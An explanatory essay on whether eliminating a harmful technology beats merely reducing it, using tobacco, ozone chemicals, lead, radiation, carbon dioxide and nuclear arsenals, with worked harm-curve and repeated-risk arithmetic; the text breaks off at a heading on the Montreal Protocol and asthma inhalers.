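# Eliminating a harmful technology or only reducing it: how to weigh the two outcomes

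## What is being compared when elimination is set against reduction

Governments try to end some harmful technologies and practices and only reduce others. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, countries have stopped making most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. With alcohol and car exhaust, governments seek only a reduction and accept that some use and damage will continue. People disagree about which approach is right in many cases, including nuclear weapons, tobacco, coal and animal farming, often because they are comparing different things.

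In *A world without nuclear weapons?*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2009) complained that almost nobody in the disarmament debate had asked why a world with no nuclear weapons should be safer than a world with some. Four American elder statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, had called for a world free of nuclear weapons, and President Obama had endorsed the goal. Schelling thought deep cuts made sense and might need little analysis, but he wanted someone to argue for the last step, from some to none. His own worry was that disarmed governments would keep the means to rearm quickly. The question of why none should be better than a little also applies well beyond weapons.

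### Outcomes, policies and demands

People often confuse three comparisons between elimination and reduction. The first is between outcomes, a world with none of the technology, however that was achieved, and a world with some. The second is between policies, such as a ban and a limit. Governments choose policies rather than outcomes, and the results are uncertain because a ban can leave a lot of use behind and a limit can miss its target. The third is between public demands. Campaigners and diplomats choose which demand to make, and they may ask for zero without expecting to get it.

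With cigarettes, judging an outcome can give a different answer from judging the policy meant to achieve it. In *The case for banning cigarettes*, the philosophers Grill and Voigt (2015) argue for a complete ban on sales. Lifelong smokers lose about ten years of life, and tobacco kills five to six million people a year. Grill and Voigt hold that these harms outweigh the loss of freedom and of whatever good people get from smoking. But they assume that the ban works, and they compare it only with the status quo. They say that a judgement about a real ban would have to take smuggling and black markets into account. Their argument is therefore about outcomes, and the comparison is rather lopsided because it sets no smoking against today's level of smoking rather than a tenth of that level.

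The evidence on policies is messier. Australia taxes cigarettes very heavily and restricts the sale of vapes, but it has not banned cigarettes. Official estimates put the black market's share of nicotine consumption at 80% in 2025, up from 12% in 2017, according to AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*. Total consumption rose by 40% over the period, faster than the population. The government's commissioner had put the illicit share of tobacco at 50–60%, so the size of the problem is uncertain. A ban on sales would hand all the remaining trade to illegal dealers. Someone who wants a world without smoking can therefore reasonably doubt that a ban would achieve it, though the Australian figures also give reason to doubt that limits are safe.

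In *Why not just ban the sale of tobacco?*, the New Zealand public health researcher Richard Edwards (2014) deliberately separated demands from policy. Writing about a national goal of almost no smoking by 2025, he wanted stronger measures short of a ban first, along with a public debate about a "national quit date", some years off, when companies would have to stop selling tobacco. Schelling similarly allowed that the abstract goal of zero weapons may help to motivate cuts.

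Sometimes the dispute between elimination and reduction is only about what to ask for, as it was over coal at the 2021 UN climate talks in Glasgow. India's environment minister asked how anyone could expect developing countries to promise to phase out coal while they still had their development to see to, as S&P Global (2021) reported. The final text, according to Carbon Brief's *COP26*, called for a "phasedown" of unabated coal (coal burned without capturing the carbon) and a "phase-out" of inefficient fossil-fuel subsidies. Neither word came with a date or an amount, and no policy on coal followed automatically from either.

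### The terms

Elimination means ending all use of a technology or practice throughout the relevant area and keeping use at zero. That area might be a single country for cigarettes, but it is the whole world for nuclear weapons. Reduction means lowering the amount of use, or the harm done per use, while some use continues. The use that continues, legally or not, is called residual use, and the damage it does is called residual harm. A partial measure is any rule or programme that aims at reduction, such as a tax, a quota or a safety standard.

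Public health uses more precise terms. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, reserves "elimination" for zero cases within a defined area, maintained by continued effort, and "eradication" for permanent zero worldwide, after which the effort can stop. "Control" means holding a disease at a locally acceptable level. Whether zero requires continued effort will considerably affect costs. Health officials also speak of eliminating a disease "as a public health problem", which in practice means reducing it to a low level.

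A phase-out schedule ends at zero, while a phase-down schedule ends above it. The standard example of a phase-down is that of HFCs, the refrigerant gases that replaced ozone-destroying ones and turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries cut HFC production and consumption by 80% or 85% over several decades, with possible exemptions for some uses in very hot countries, according to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). *The cold truth about HFC phasedowns*, in the trade paper ACHR News, stresses that a phase-out, as applied to the older chemicals, requires a complete end to a substance's production and import, whereas the HFC phase-down contains no production ban.

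A ban with exemptions forbids a use in general and permits it in named cases. Britain's Tobacco and Vapes Act, which received Royal Assent in April 2026 (Partridge (2026), *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*), includes a small example: it bans vape vending machines but allows them in adult mental health hospitals in England. The Act's main provision is a phase-out by birth year. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024) explains that from January 2027 shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, while older smokers can still buy it. The Act is therefore designed to end legal tobacco sales eventually, but they will continue for decades.

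"Harm reduction" is a narrower term than "reduction". The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) applies "harm reduction" to a policy, such as needle exchange, that assumes the behaviour may continue and aims to lower the total damage, including the damage from continuing. Such a policy can succeed even if the number of users rises, provided that each does much less harm. The definition doesn't rule out that a policy aimed purely at abstinence might do the least harm in the end.

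### The baseline

Judging a measure's effect requires a baseline, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without it. Diplomats also use the word for a fixed reference level based on past use, as when they say that a country will cut HFCs by 85% "from baseline". Judging the treaty requires the first kind of baseline, a forecast. According to UNEP, yearly HFC emissions without the treaty would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. Measuring only the fall from the reference level would leave out the growth that the treaty prevents.

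Smoking, by contrast, is forecast to decline even without the British law. According to the public health professor Linda Bauld's summary of the modelling behind the law, the share of people aged 14 and over who smoke would fall from 12.4% in 2023 to 4.9% in 2100 if existing tobacco policies continued. With the law, it would reach 1.5% in 2056 and effectively zero by 2100. The law would therefore account for 4.9 points of the 12.4-point fall by 2100.

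The Adam Smith Institute's *Why the generational ban isn't necessary* forecasts that smoking among the young will fall to "smoke-free" levels by 2027 without a new law. British policy has used "smoke-free" to mean 5% or less, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill Impact assessment* (2024) gives a rate of 9.8% for 18- to 24-year-olds in 2023. If the forecast covers the same age group, the rate would have to roughly halve in four years, which looks optimistic.

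The impact assessment states a goal of 0% smoking but compares only two options, the new law and doing nothing. It can therefore show that the law is better than doing nothing, but not that it is better than a tougher set of partial measures.

### The accounting

Let q be the amount of use that remains. The net value of stopping at q is

W(q) = B(q) − D(q) − C(q) − S(q)

where B is the benefit that people get from the use, D is the harm it does, C is the cost of enforcement, and S is the cost of side effects, meaning consequences of the measure other than the change in the harm it targets. (A welcome side effect enters S as a negative cost.) The Institute of Medicine counts enforcement spending, state intrusion and the crime that regulation generates as harms. That is fine too, so long as nobody enters the same cost twice.

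Real assessments tend to include some of these terms and leave out others. The British assessment of the tobacco law puts the benefits at £33.4 billion over 30 years, £27.3 billion of it from higher productivity, and the costs at £3.0 billion, mostly the lost profits of retailers and wholesalers. Its summary has no line for illegal trade or for any enjoyment future smokers would have had, though Grill and Voigt, who want a ban, grant that smoking can do some people good. The assessment covers side effects elsewhere, citing an American study in which restrictions on vape flavours led to 15 extra cigarettes sold for every small vape pod not sold.

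Economists usually find the best q by asking about one unit at a time. Let one more unit of use remain, and people gain its benefit, suffer its harm, and save whatever it would have cost to suppress. The unit is worth leaving alone if the gain and the saving together exceed the harm. The best level, q*, is where the two sides balance:

B′(q*) − C′(q*) − S′(q*) = D′(q*)

The prime marks the change from one extra unit. C′ and S′ are normally negative, because enforcement gets cheaper and black markets shrink as more legal use remains, so subtracting them adds to the left-hand side. This is the textbook rule that marginal benefit equals marginal cost, and it usually implies that some use should remain. Users give up what they value least first, so the last uses to go are the ones they value most, and those users are also the hardest to stop. In the usual pollution model, the first units also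 do little damage.

In an invented example, q is a percentage of present use. The most valued unit is worth 20 to its user, the value falls steadily to zero for the hundredth unit, and every unit does 25 of harm. Every unit does more harm than it is worth, so zero is the best outcome before counting the cost of reaching it. Suppose that the cost of suppression, including enforcement and side effects, rises steadily from zero for the easiest unit to 10 for the hardest, which is also the most valued. Leaving that unit in use keeps 20 of benefit and saves 10 of suppression cost, for a total of 30, which is more than the 25 of harm. With suppression included, the best level is about 17% of present use, although zero is still the better outcome considered alone.

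For zero to be best, the harm from any residual amount must be at least as great as the benefit of that amount plus the extra cost of suppressing it:

D(q) ≥ B(q) + [C(0) − C(q)] + [S(0) − S(q)], for every q above zero

The condition can be met if the harm is large enough. In the example, if the harm rose from 25 to 35 a unit, even the most valued use should go. The condition can also be met if the cost of control vanishes once use reaches zero. *Eradication versus control*, by Barrett, makes this case for disease. A country that has almost wiped out a disease must keep vaccinating forever, whereas a world that has wiped it out can stop. Barrett therefore argues that where eradication is feasible, the best choice is either eradication or fairly modest control, and never very intense control kept up indefinitely. For smallpox, he estimates a one-time cost of about $100 million and savings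 of $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those savings are worth about $45 billion, or 450 times the cost. In the invented example, zero use would likewise be better than 17% if all suppression costs ended once use reached zero. Those costs rarely end for a technology, because people can remake what they know how to make, so somebody has to keep watch.

### Where the textbook rule can fail

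The rule finds the best level of use by moving in whichever direction raises W until no small change improves it, which works if the curves are smooth and W has only one peak. But harm can rise steeply at low levels of use. Grill and Voigt note that men who smoke one to four cigarettes a day have three times the lung cancer risk of men who never smoked. If the first few units do most of the damage, W can have one peak at zero and another at a much higher level of use, and a government that improves matters step by step may settle on the peak where W is lower.

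W(q) also doesn't account for whether q can be reached or will last. Zero is worth less if rivals could race to rearm than if it is secure, a limit can erode, as Australia's did, and an attempt to reach zero may fail.

Making a product safer can also change how people behave. The Institute of Medicine writes total harm as harmfulness per use, times intensity per user, times the number of users, and warns that the three are linked. A safer product may attract new users or give existing users less reason to quit. The size of this effect has to be measured case by case. An early study of car safety found that riskier driving more than cancelled the gains from safer cars, but later research refuted it. In one estimate, air bags cut deaths by 14% to 26%, although deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose.

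Finally, W adds everybody's gains and losses into one sum, and some moral reasons do not fit into a sum. In Britain, 20.2% of people in routine and manual jobs smoke, against 7.9% in managerial and professional ones. Grill and Voigt observe that many tobacco measures work better on the well-off, so partial success can widen the gap in health, while an effective ban would stop everyone from smoking. They count this in favour of elimination, separately from the number of lives saved. They also count against elimination that a ban overrides the choice of people who know the risks and want to smoke anyway, however few they are.

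## How harm depends on how much of the technology remains

Whether eliminating a technology is much better than leaving a little of it in use depends first on how total harm changes as use falls. This relation is the harm curve, D(q) in the formula for net value. Two technologies can do the same harm at full use but have such different harm curves that a 50% cut in use removes nearly all the harm in one case and almost none in the other.

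### Four shapes

Harm is proportional if every unit of use does the same damage. It is convex if each added unit does more damage than the one before, so that the first cuts from full use help most. It is saturating if the first few units do most of the damage, so that cuts help little until use is close to zero. A threshold is an amount of use at which harm starts, jumps or becomes irreversible.

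In the table, use runs from 0 to 100 and harm at full use is 500 in every row.

| Harm curve | Formula | Share of harm removed by halving use | Share removed by ending the last 5% of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | D = 5q | 50% | 5% |
| Convex | D = 0.05q² | 75% | 0.25% |
| Saturating | D = 500(1 − e^(−q/10)) | 0.7% | 39% |
| Threshold at 20 | D = 500 from q = 20 upwards, otherwise 0 | 0% | 0% |

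In the threshold row, neither cut does any good because neither crosses the threshold of 20. Cutting use from 100 to 21 would also have no benefit, while cutting it to 19 would remove all the harm, so eliminating the remaining 19 would add nothing. If the threshold were 60, halving use would be enough. A threshold therefore favours elimination only if it is close to zero.

Often nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The chance that a level of use q exceeds the threshold is then q/100, so expected harm is 500 × q/100, or 5q, the same as in the proportional curve. Every cut now has some value because it might bring use below the threshold.

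### Why the middle can be the worst place to stop

The harm curve matters more once the comparison includes the benefits of use. Suppose the benefit is B = 10q − 0.05q², so that the first unit is worth about 10 and the hundredth almost nothing. If we leave out enforcement and side effects for now, net value is benefit minus harm.

| Use remaining | Benefit | Convex harm | Net value | Saturating harm | Net value |
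|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 164 | 16 | 148 | 417 | −254 |
| 50 | 375 | 125 | 250 | 497 | −122 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If harm is convex, halving use is best. At 50 units, one more unit would add 5 to both benefit and harm, so the textbook rule of setting marginal benefit equal to marginal harm gives the right answer.

When harm saturates, halving use is worse than either doing nothing or eliminating the technology. The first unit adds about 48 of harm and 10 of benefit. By the fiftieth unit nearly all the damage is done, and the next unit adds about 5 of benefit and only 0.3 of harm. A government that starts cutting from full use therefore gives up benefits for almost no added safety. The net outcome keeps getting worse until use falls to about 18 units, and only cuts below that level make up the loss.

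Whether zero or full use is better depends on the size of the harm, and the two are equal here because of the numbers chosen. If the harm levels off at 600 instead of 500, full use has a net value of −100 and zero is clearly best. But a government that reduced use step by step would stay stuck at full use, because people would be better off than at the start only once use fell below about 2% of its present level. If the harm levels off at 400, full use is best. No intermediate level is best in any of these cases, because the harm rises quickly at low levels of use and then levels off.

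Economists call this the problem of non-convexity. The problem arises when harm is not convex, but the name refers to the set of outcomes that an economy can produce. That set is convex if a mixture of any two possible outcomes is also possible. William Baumol and David Bradford showed in *Detrimental Externalities and Non-Convexity of the Production Set* (1972) that the set loses this property when one activity does enough damage to another. In *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* (2012), a chapter of a textbook whose second edition came out in 1988, Baumol and Oates conclude that society may therefore face several local optima instead of a single optimum. Taxes cannot remove the extra optima, and they may steer the economy away from the best one.

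Mallory (1988), in *La pollution est non convexe*, gives the example of a slaughterhouse that pollutes a river so badly that a brewery downstream must close. Further pollution then does the brewery no more damage, so the harm curve goes flat. A modest clean-up that still leaves the water unfit for brewing costs money but brings no benefit. On this accounting, the river should be cleaned enough for brewing, in one step, if the brewery's profits would exceed the cost, and left dirty otherwise.

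Mallory also used a real case, a dump for toxic liquids that opened in the 1960s at Ville Mercier, Québec, in sandy soil surrounded by rich farmland. The lagoons drained into the ground almost as fast as trucks filled them. An incinerator replaced them in 1972, but the liquids had already soaked in, and in 1982 the province banned a large cannery and many farms in six municipalities from drawing groundwater. For the farmers, water went from usable to unusable at a particular level of contamination. Mallory argued that such abrupt changes must be common, since drinking, fishing and food processing each have their own level.

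In 1986 the economist Paul Burrows thought it unclear whether pollution usually produces non-convexities that affect the choice of policy. He also pointed out that a local peak may still be a big improvement on no policy. That is a good defence of partial measures when the nearest peak lies some way below present use, but it doesn't help in the saturating example, where the nearest peak is present use. Mallory's remedy was to estimate costs and benefits over the whole range first, jump to the most promising region, and adjust in small steps from there. He admitted that the damage is much harder to estimate than the cost of control.

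### Lead and fine particles

Lead is a well-studied case in which harm appears to grow more slowly as exposure rises. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*, pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy. They compared the children's IQ scores with the lead in their blood, adjusting for the mother's IQ and education, birth weight and the home environment. An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, an increase from 10 to 20 with a loss of 1.9, and an increase from 20 to 30 with a loss of 1.1. The loss per microgram was about half a point at the bottom of the range and a tenth of a point at the top. They found no threshold below which the association with lower IQ disappeared.

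In their formula, every halving of blood lead gains about 1.9 points, whether from 30 to 15 or from 5 to 2.5. If a group of children all have a level of 30, halving everyone's level gains 1.9 points per child. Bringing half of the children down to 2.4 and leaving the others at 30 gains 6.9 points for each child helped, or about 3.5 averaged over the whole group, even though it removes slightly less lead in total. When harm levels off at higher exposures, near-elimination in some places can therefore do more good overall than an even cut everywhere, but it does nothing for people in the other places.

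The steeper slope at low blood lead levels is probably real, though some toxicologists suspected a statistical artefact. Blood lead values are mostly low with a long tail of high ones, while IQ scores follow a bell curve, and Bowers and Beck argued that plotting one against the other must produce a bent line. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead* responds that straight lines fitted separately to the low and high ranges of the pooled data also show a steeper slope in the low range. *Intelligence gain and social cost savings attributable to environmental lead exposure reduction* reports that a later re-evaluation of the same data reached the same result.

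There is less evidence, though, at the low levels where the choice is between a little lead and none. Only 103 of the 1,333 children had always stayed below 7.5 micrograms, and nobody can extend the formula to zero, because it would predict an infinite loss there. *The Protean Toxicities of Lead* describes a study of 261 children with an average level of just 1.7, in which those with more lead still scored lower. American health officials lowered the level at which they considered exposure undue from 60 micrograms before 1970 to 10 in 1991, and they now use a reference level of 3.5.

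The same shape may hold for fine particles in the air. *Applying Integrated Exposure-Response Functions to PM2.5 Pollution in India* uses curves in which the effect on the risk of death from chronic lung disease, measured on a logarithmic scale, roughly triples as the concentration rises from 10 to 20 micrograms per cubic metre, but grows by only 7% from 100 to 110. A very polluted Indian city would therefore have to make deep cuts before it saw most of the gain.

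Studies disagree, however, about how mortality rises with particulate pollution. *Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Matter and Mortality*, a review for the World Health Organization's air quality guidelines, lists six studies that found no departure from a straight line, as well as European, Canadian and Chinese studies that found a steeper slope at low levels. A large American study instead found lower relative risks below about 10 micrograms per cubic metre. According to *Model misspecification, measurement error, and apparent supralinearity in the concentration-response relationship*, nearly all the major cohort studies have assumed a straight line. Indian officials could make a serious mistake by relying on the wrong curve, because a cut from 110 to 100 micrograms would reduce deaths meaningfully on one curve and very little on another.

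### Radiation

Regulators assume that every dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer and that twice the dose adds twice as much, which is called the linear no-threshold model. The legal limit for the public is 100 millirem a year above background radiation. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate that this dose would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35%. Under the same model, 3 millirem a year, the current objective for waste water from nuclear plants, would add about 0.01 of a percentage point.

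If harm is proportional to dose, each millirem removed is worth the same 0.0035 of a point, whether it is the first or the last, so "no safe dose" is not an argument for zero, though people often hear it as one. An operator should keep removing millirems while that is cheap and stop when it becomes too expensive. American rules have long required this in principle, since operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". But the health physicist Emily Caffrey told Pappas that in practice people pushed doses as low as possible and forgot the word "reasonably".

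In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping that requirement, so operators would no longer have to lower public doses that are already under 25 millirem a year. The NRC is keeping the linear model, under which 24 millirem is also harmful, so it has to justify the cut-off by the cost of lowering doses further. President Trump had called the model flawed in a 2025 executive order and told the NRC to consider fixed limits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the NRC considered a threshold below which radiation would count as safe, but rejected it for lack of scientific support.

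*Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* describes the cancer risk as well established above 100 milligrays and the shape of the dose-response curve below that as an open question. For gamma rays, 100 milligrays is about 10,000 millirem, or 100 years of exposure at the public limit. AIP's FYI reports that at a public NRC meeting in July 2025, some speakers called the linear model inappropriate for low doses and others said that recent science supports it. In a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers, David Richardson and colleagues found a steeper slope when they looked only at doses below 100 milligrays. If they are right, the last cuts in dose prevent more cancer than the NRC assumes, but if there is a threshold, cuts below it prevent none. The linear model is partly a compromise between these possibilities, much as not knowing where a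 threshold lies makes expected harm proportional to how much of a technology remains.

### Carbon dioxide

Unlike radiation doses and tobacco smoke, carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere. Warming depends roughly on the total amount people have ever emitted. *The Physical Science Basis* (Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 2021) put the effect at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Emissions are now about 42 billion tonnes a year, according to the Global Carbon Project's budget for 2025. At that rate, carbon dioxide adds about 1.9°C per century. Half the rate would add about 0.95°C, and 5% of it just under 0.1°C.

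Warming therefore continues until net emissions are about zero. Halving emissions and holding them at that rate only delays any given temperature, doubling the time it takes to get there. When emissions stop, the temperature roughly levels off. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall and colleagues, 2020) compared climate models and found that fifty years after emissions ceased, the further change lay between −0.36°C and +0.29°C, with an average close to zero. Because the temperature doesn't quickly fall back, stopping emissions does not undo the damage already done, just as closing the lagoons at Ville Mercier did not clean the groundwater.

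Economists usually assume that each extra degree of warming does more damage than the one before. William Nordhaus's *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017) estimated a loss of 2.1% of world income at 3°C of warming and 8.5% at 6°C, about four times the loss for twice the warming. Many climate economists think these figures are too low, but most models keep this pattern. The last 5% of emissions do no more damage per tonne than other emissions in the same year, and they add little warming in a century. But each tonne does more damage the hotter the world already is, and the total damage keeps rising for as long as these emissions continue.

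Stopping global warming requires net carbon dioxide emissions to reach zero. A country can therefore keep burning some coal or oil, provided that it takes as much carbon dioxide out of the air as it puts in, and that the removal is real and lasts.

### Nuclear arsenals

Nuclear war could also affect the climate. Soot from burning cities would dim the sun for years and ruin harvests if enough of it reached the upper atmosphere. Some writers have concluded that some number of weapons must be small enough to be safe for the world but still large enough to deter an attack. Skeptic's *80 Years Since Nagasaki* proposes cutting the world's stockpile from over 10,000 warheads to 1,000 by 2050 and to fewer than 100 by 2100, arguing that a war fought with so few would not end civilisation. The essay gives no modelling to support the figure.

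In *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* (2022), Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues simulated the soot, weather and harvests after nuclear wars of different sizes, assuming that countries stopped trading food.

| Weapons exploded on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
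| 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. These figures look much more like saturating harm than like a threshold. Cutting 4,400 weapons to 500, or by 89%, would still leave nearly half of the famine. By Skeptic's figures, the world has already cut its stockpile from about 70,000 warheads to about 10,000, or by 86%. That may well have made war or accidents less likely, but if Xia and colleagues are right, it left enough weapons to starve most of humanity. Even 100 small weapons would leave a quarter of a billion people without food.

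Joshua Pearce and David Denkenberger reached the figure of 100 differently in *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (2018). They asked how many warheads a country could fire before the damage to the climate killed large numbers of its own people, even if nobody fired back. They argued that a country gains nothing from having more than that. But their limit applies to each country, so the nine nuclear-armed states could have 900 warheads between them, well within the range where Xia and colleagues find that billions would go without food. The former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans has proposed an even higher world total, 2,000, as a stage on the way to elimination.

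All these limits assume a large amount of soot, which some physicists doubt. Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory simulated the fires from a war with 100 small weapons in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018). Far less soot reached the upper atmosphere than in the earlier work, and they found no significant cooling. Robock and other climate scientists replied that the simulated city had too little to burn to represent a dense South Asian city. If Reisner and colleagues are right, the worst climatic effects would take many more weapons or never occur, and deaths from blast and fire would be the main harm to count.

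Nobody can test where the threshold for harm lies, so an arsenal limit is best treated as a bet that the remaining weapons fall below it. Each cut lowers the chance of being above the threshold, but no particular number guarantees safety. Whether small arsenals are stable or tempt someone to strike first is a separate problem.

### A small risk taken every year

So far the amount of harm has been what varies. With nuclear weapons the likelihood of a war varies as well, and governments run the risk again every year. Skeptic's list of close calls includes a B-52 that crashed in North Carolina with two nuclear bombs aboard and a NATO exercise in 1983 that Soviet officials misread as preparation for an attack. Suppose that the chance of an irreversible catastrophe is the same each year and call it r. The chance of getting through T years is then

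(1 − r)^T

because the world has to be lucky T times in a row.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Halving a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe is very valuable over a century, because it raises the chance of survival by 24 percentage points, though ending the risk would add another 39. Over a thousand years, halving it is almost worthless, because catastrophe is nearly certain either way. The total chance of catastrophe is a saturating function of the yearly risk: it levels off as the yearly risk rises, and does so more sharply over longer periods. This is true even if the yearly risk is proportional to the number of weapons, so a harm curve that is convex or proportional for one year can become saturating over a millennium.

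It is tempting to conclude that only zero will do in the long run. Any constant risk above zero does bring the chance of permanent survival down to nothing. But the risk need not be constant. If the yearly risks are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, each below 100%, the chance of surviving for ever is the product

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

and this is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite. One half of the proof is short. Since 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), the product is never more than e raised to minus the sum, and an infinite sum forces it to zero. For the other half, once the risks are below 50%, 1 − r is at least e^(−2r), so a finite sum keeps the product above zero.

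If an annual risk starts at 1% and shrinks by 2% of itself each year, the yearly risks add up to 0.5, and the chance of surviving forever is about 61%. If the risk is instead halved once and stays at 0.5% a year, the chance of surviving the first century is also about 61%, but the chance of surviving longer keeps falling towards zero. Steady reduction can therefore leave a chance of surviving forever even if the risk never reaches zero.

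"For ever" can also mislead in the other direction, because we can use the sum test to find out whether catastrophe is certain eventually, but we learn little from it about the next thousand years. If the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on, the sum grows without limit and catastrophe is certain eventually, yet the chance of surviving a million years is about 87%. For any practical purpose, this is far better than a constant risk of 0.1% a year.

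Eliminating the last bit of a single risk matters less than the table suggests, for two reasons. The first is that other risks remain. If nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and everything else that could end civilisation has a combined chance of 1%, then eliminating nuclear war lengthens the expected wait for a catastrophe from about 91 years to 100. If nuclear war were the only danger, eliminating it would lengthen the expected wait from 1,000 years to infinity.

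The annual risk, r, is also unknown. If it is equally likely to be 0 or 1%, the average is 0.5%, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is just over 50%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no risk at all. A known risk of 0.5% a year would give only a 0.7% chance. Forecasters who put a single best guess for r into the formula will therefore underestimate the chance of surviving over long periods.

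### Parfit's last step

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considered how much worse a catastrophe is if nobody survives. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everybody agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was very much greater.

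Derek Parfit thought that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion. Killing everyone would add 80 million deaths, but it would also prevent the survivors from having descendants. Parfit noted that the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If a billion people were alive at any time and each lived for a hundred years, 10 million billion people would live over those billion years, more than a million times the number alive now. Parfit thought that two quite different groups should agree with him: utilitarians, who would count the lost happiness, and people who care most about science, the arts and moral progress, all of which might still be at an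 early stage.

One reply is that people who never exist lose nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality asks us to make people happy and is neutral about making happy people. On that view, extinction is worse than the 99% war mainly because of the 80 million extra deaths, and the vast difference Parfit saw between the two disappears. Earlier in the same book, Parfit had argued that large policies change who meets whom and so who is born. A policy of using up resources may therefore leave people badly off who would not have existed without it. If only harm to particular people counts, the policy has wronged nobody, which is hard to accept. This is a problem for the simplest version of Narveson's view, but it doesn't show that creating a happy life is as good as saving one, and Parfit's total needs something close to that. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013)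 that much of what people do now would lose its point for them if humanity were about to end. That makes extinction very bad for those alive, without counting the unborn, though it does not make it a million times worse.

Others accept that future lives count but question how good they will be. If most future lives contained more suffering than happiness, losing them would count in favour of extinction. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put Parfit's comparison to the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Only about a quarter of their American participants judged the last step, from a catastrophe with survivors to extinction, to be the greater one. When told to assume a very good future, about three quarters did. Much of the disagreement with Parfit therefore seems to be about what the future will be like.

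A further objection comes from the arithmetic of repeated risk. David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), takes a world in which each century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones together is

v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Removing this century's risk altogether raises the chance of getting v/r from 1 − r to 1, so the gain is r × v/r, which is v. Making one century perfectly safe is therefore worth exactly one century, whatever the risk was. The billion years that Parfit had in mind don't add to this gain, because later risks would probably have cut them short anyway. The gain becomes enormous only if the risk falls in later centuries as well, so eliminating it temporarily is worth vastly less than eliminating it permanently.

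Parfit's argument is easy to misapply to weapons because the last step in his comparison, the death of the last 1% of people, is at the opposite end of the scale of harm from the last step in disarmament, the removal of the last few warheads. Even the largest war in the study by Xia and colleagues leaves a few billion people with food, and a war fought with 50 warheads is unlikely to kill everyone. If Parfit is right about extinction, the most valuable cut is from arsenals that might kill everyone, if any could, to arsenals that cannot. Going from there to zero could still save hundreds of millions of lives, but his argument gives that step extra weight only if a small war might lead to extinction, for instance by setting off rearmament and a larger war.

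## What the last part costs to remove

In the invented example that introduced the accounting, the best level of use was about 17% of the present level rather than zero, because the last units cost too much to suppress. The example assumed that the cost of suppressing each unit rises as use approaches zero. It usually does, but some costs stop only when use reaches zero, and they can be large enough to make the last step the most worthwhile.

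### Why the last uses cost most

Users first give up the uses they value least, but a user's loss from a ban is the difference in value between the product and its best replacement. A patient may value a drug enormously and lose nothing from a ban if another drug works just as well, while a chip factory may lose a great deal if it can't replace a few kilograms of a solvent. The users who remain after years of taxes and quotas tend to be those who would lose the most. But chemists and engineers keep finding replacements, so ending a use may be ruinous now and do little harm in fifteen years.

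The last users may also be the hardest to find. Suppose that smugglers keep 100 hidden stores among 10,000 warehouses and move them so often that inspectors can never rule out a warehouse they have already searched. The inspectors will need about 100 searches to find the first store and, once they have removed the other 99, about 10,000 more to find the last. The number rises because the stores move. If the stores stayed put and the inspectors kept a list of where they had looked, each store would take about 99 searches, including the last. Polio is harder to track than smallpox for a related reason. Nearly every smallpox patient had a visible rash, whereas fewer than 1 in 100 polio infections causes paralysis, so the virus can spread across a city unnoticed.

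Conditions also vary from place to place. Barrett points out that eradicating a disease depends on the place with the worst conditions, because good results elsewhere cannot make up for failure there. In 2004 he thought that place might be the Nigerian state of Kano.

### The Montreal Protocol and asthma inhalers

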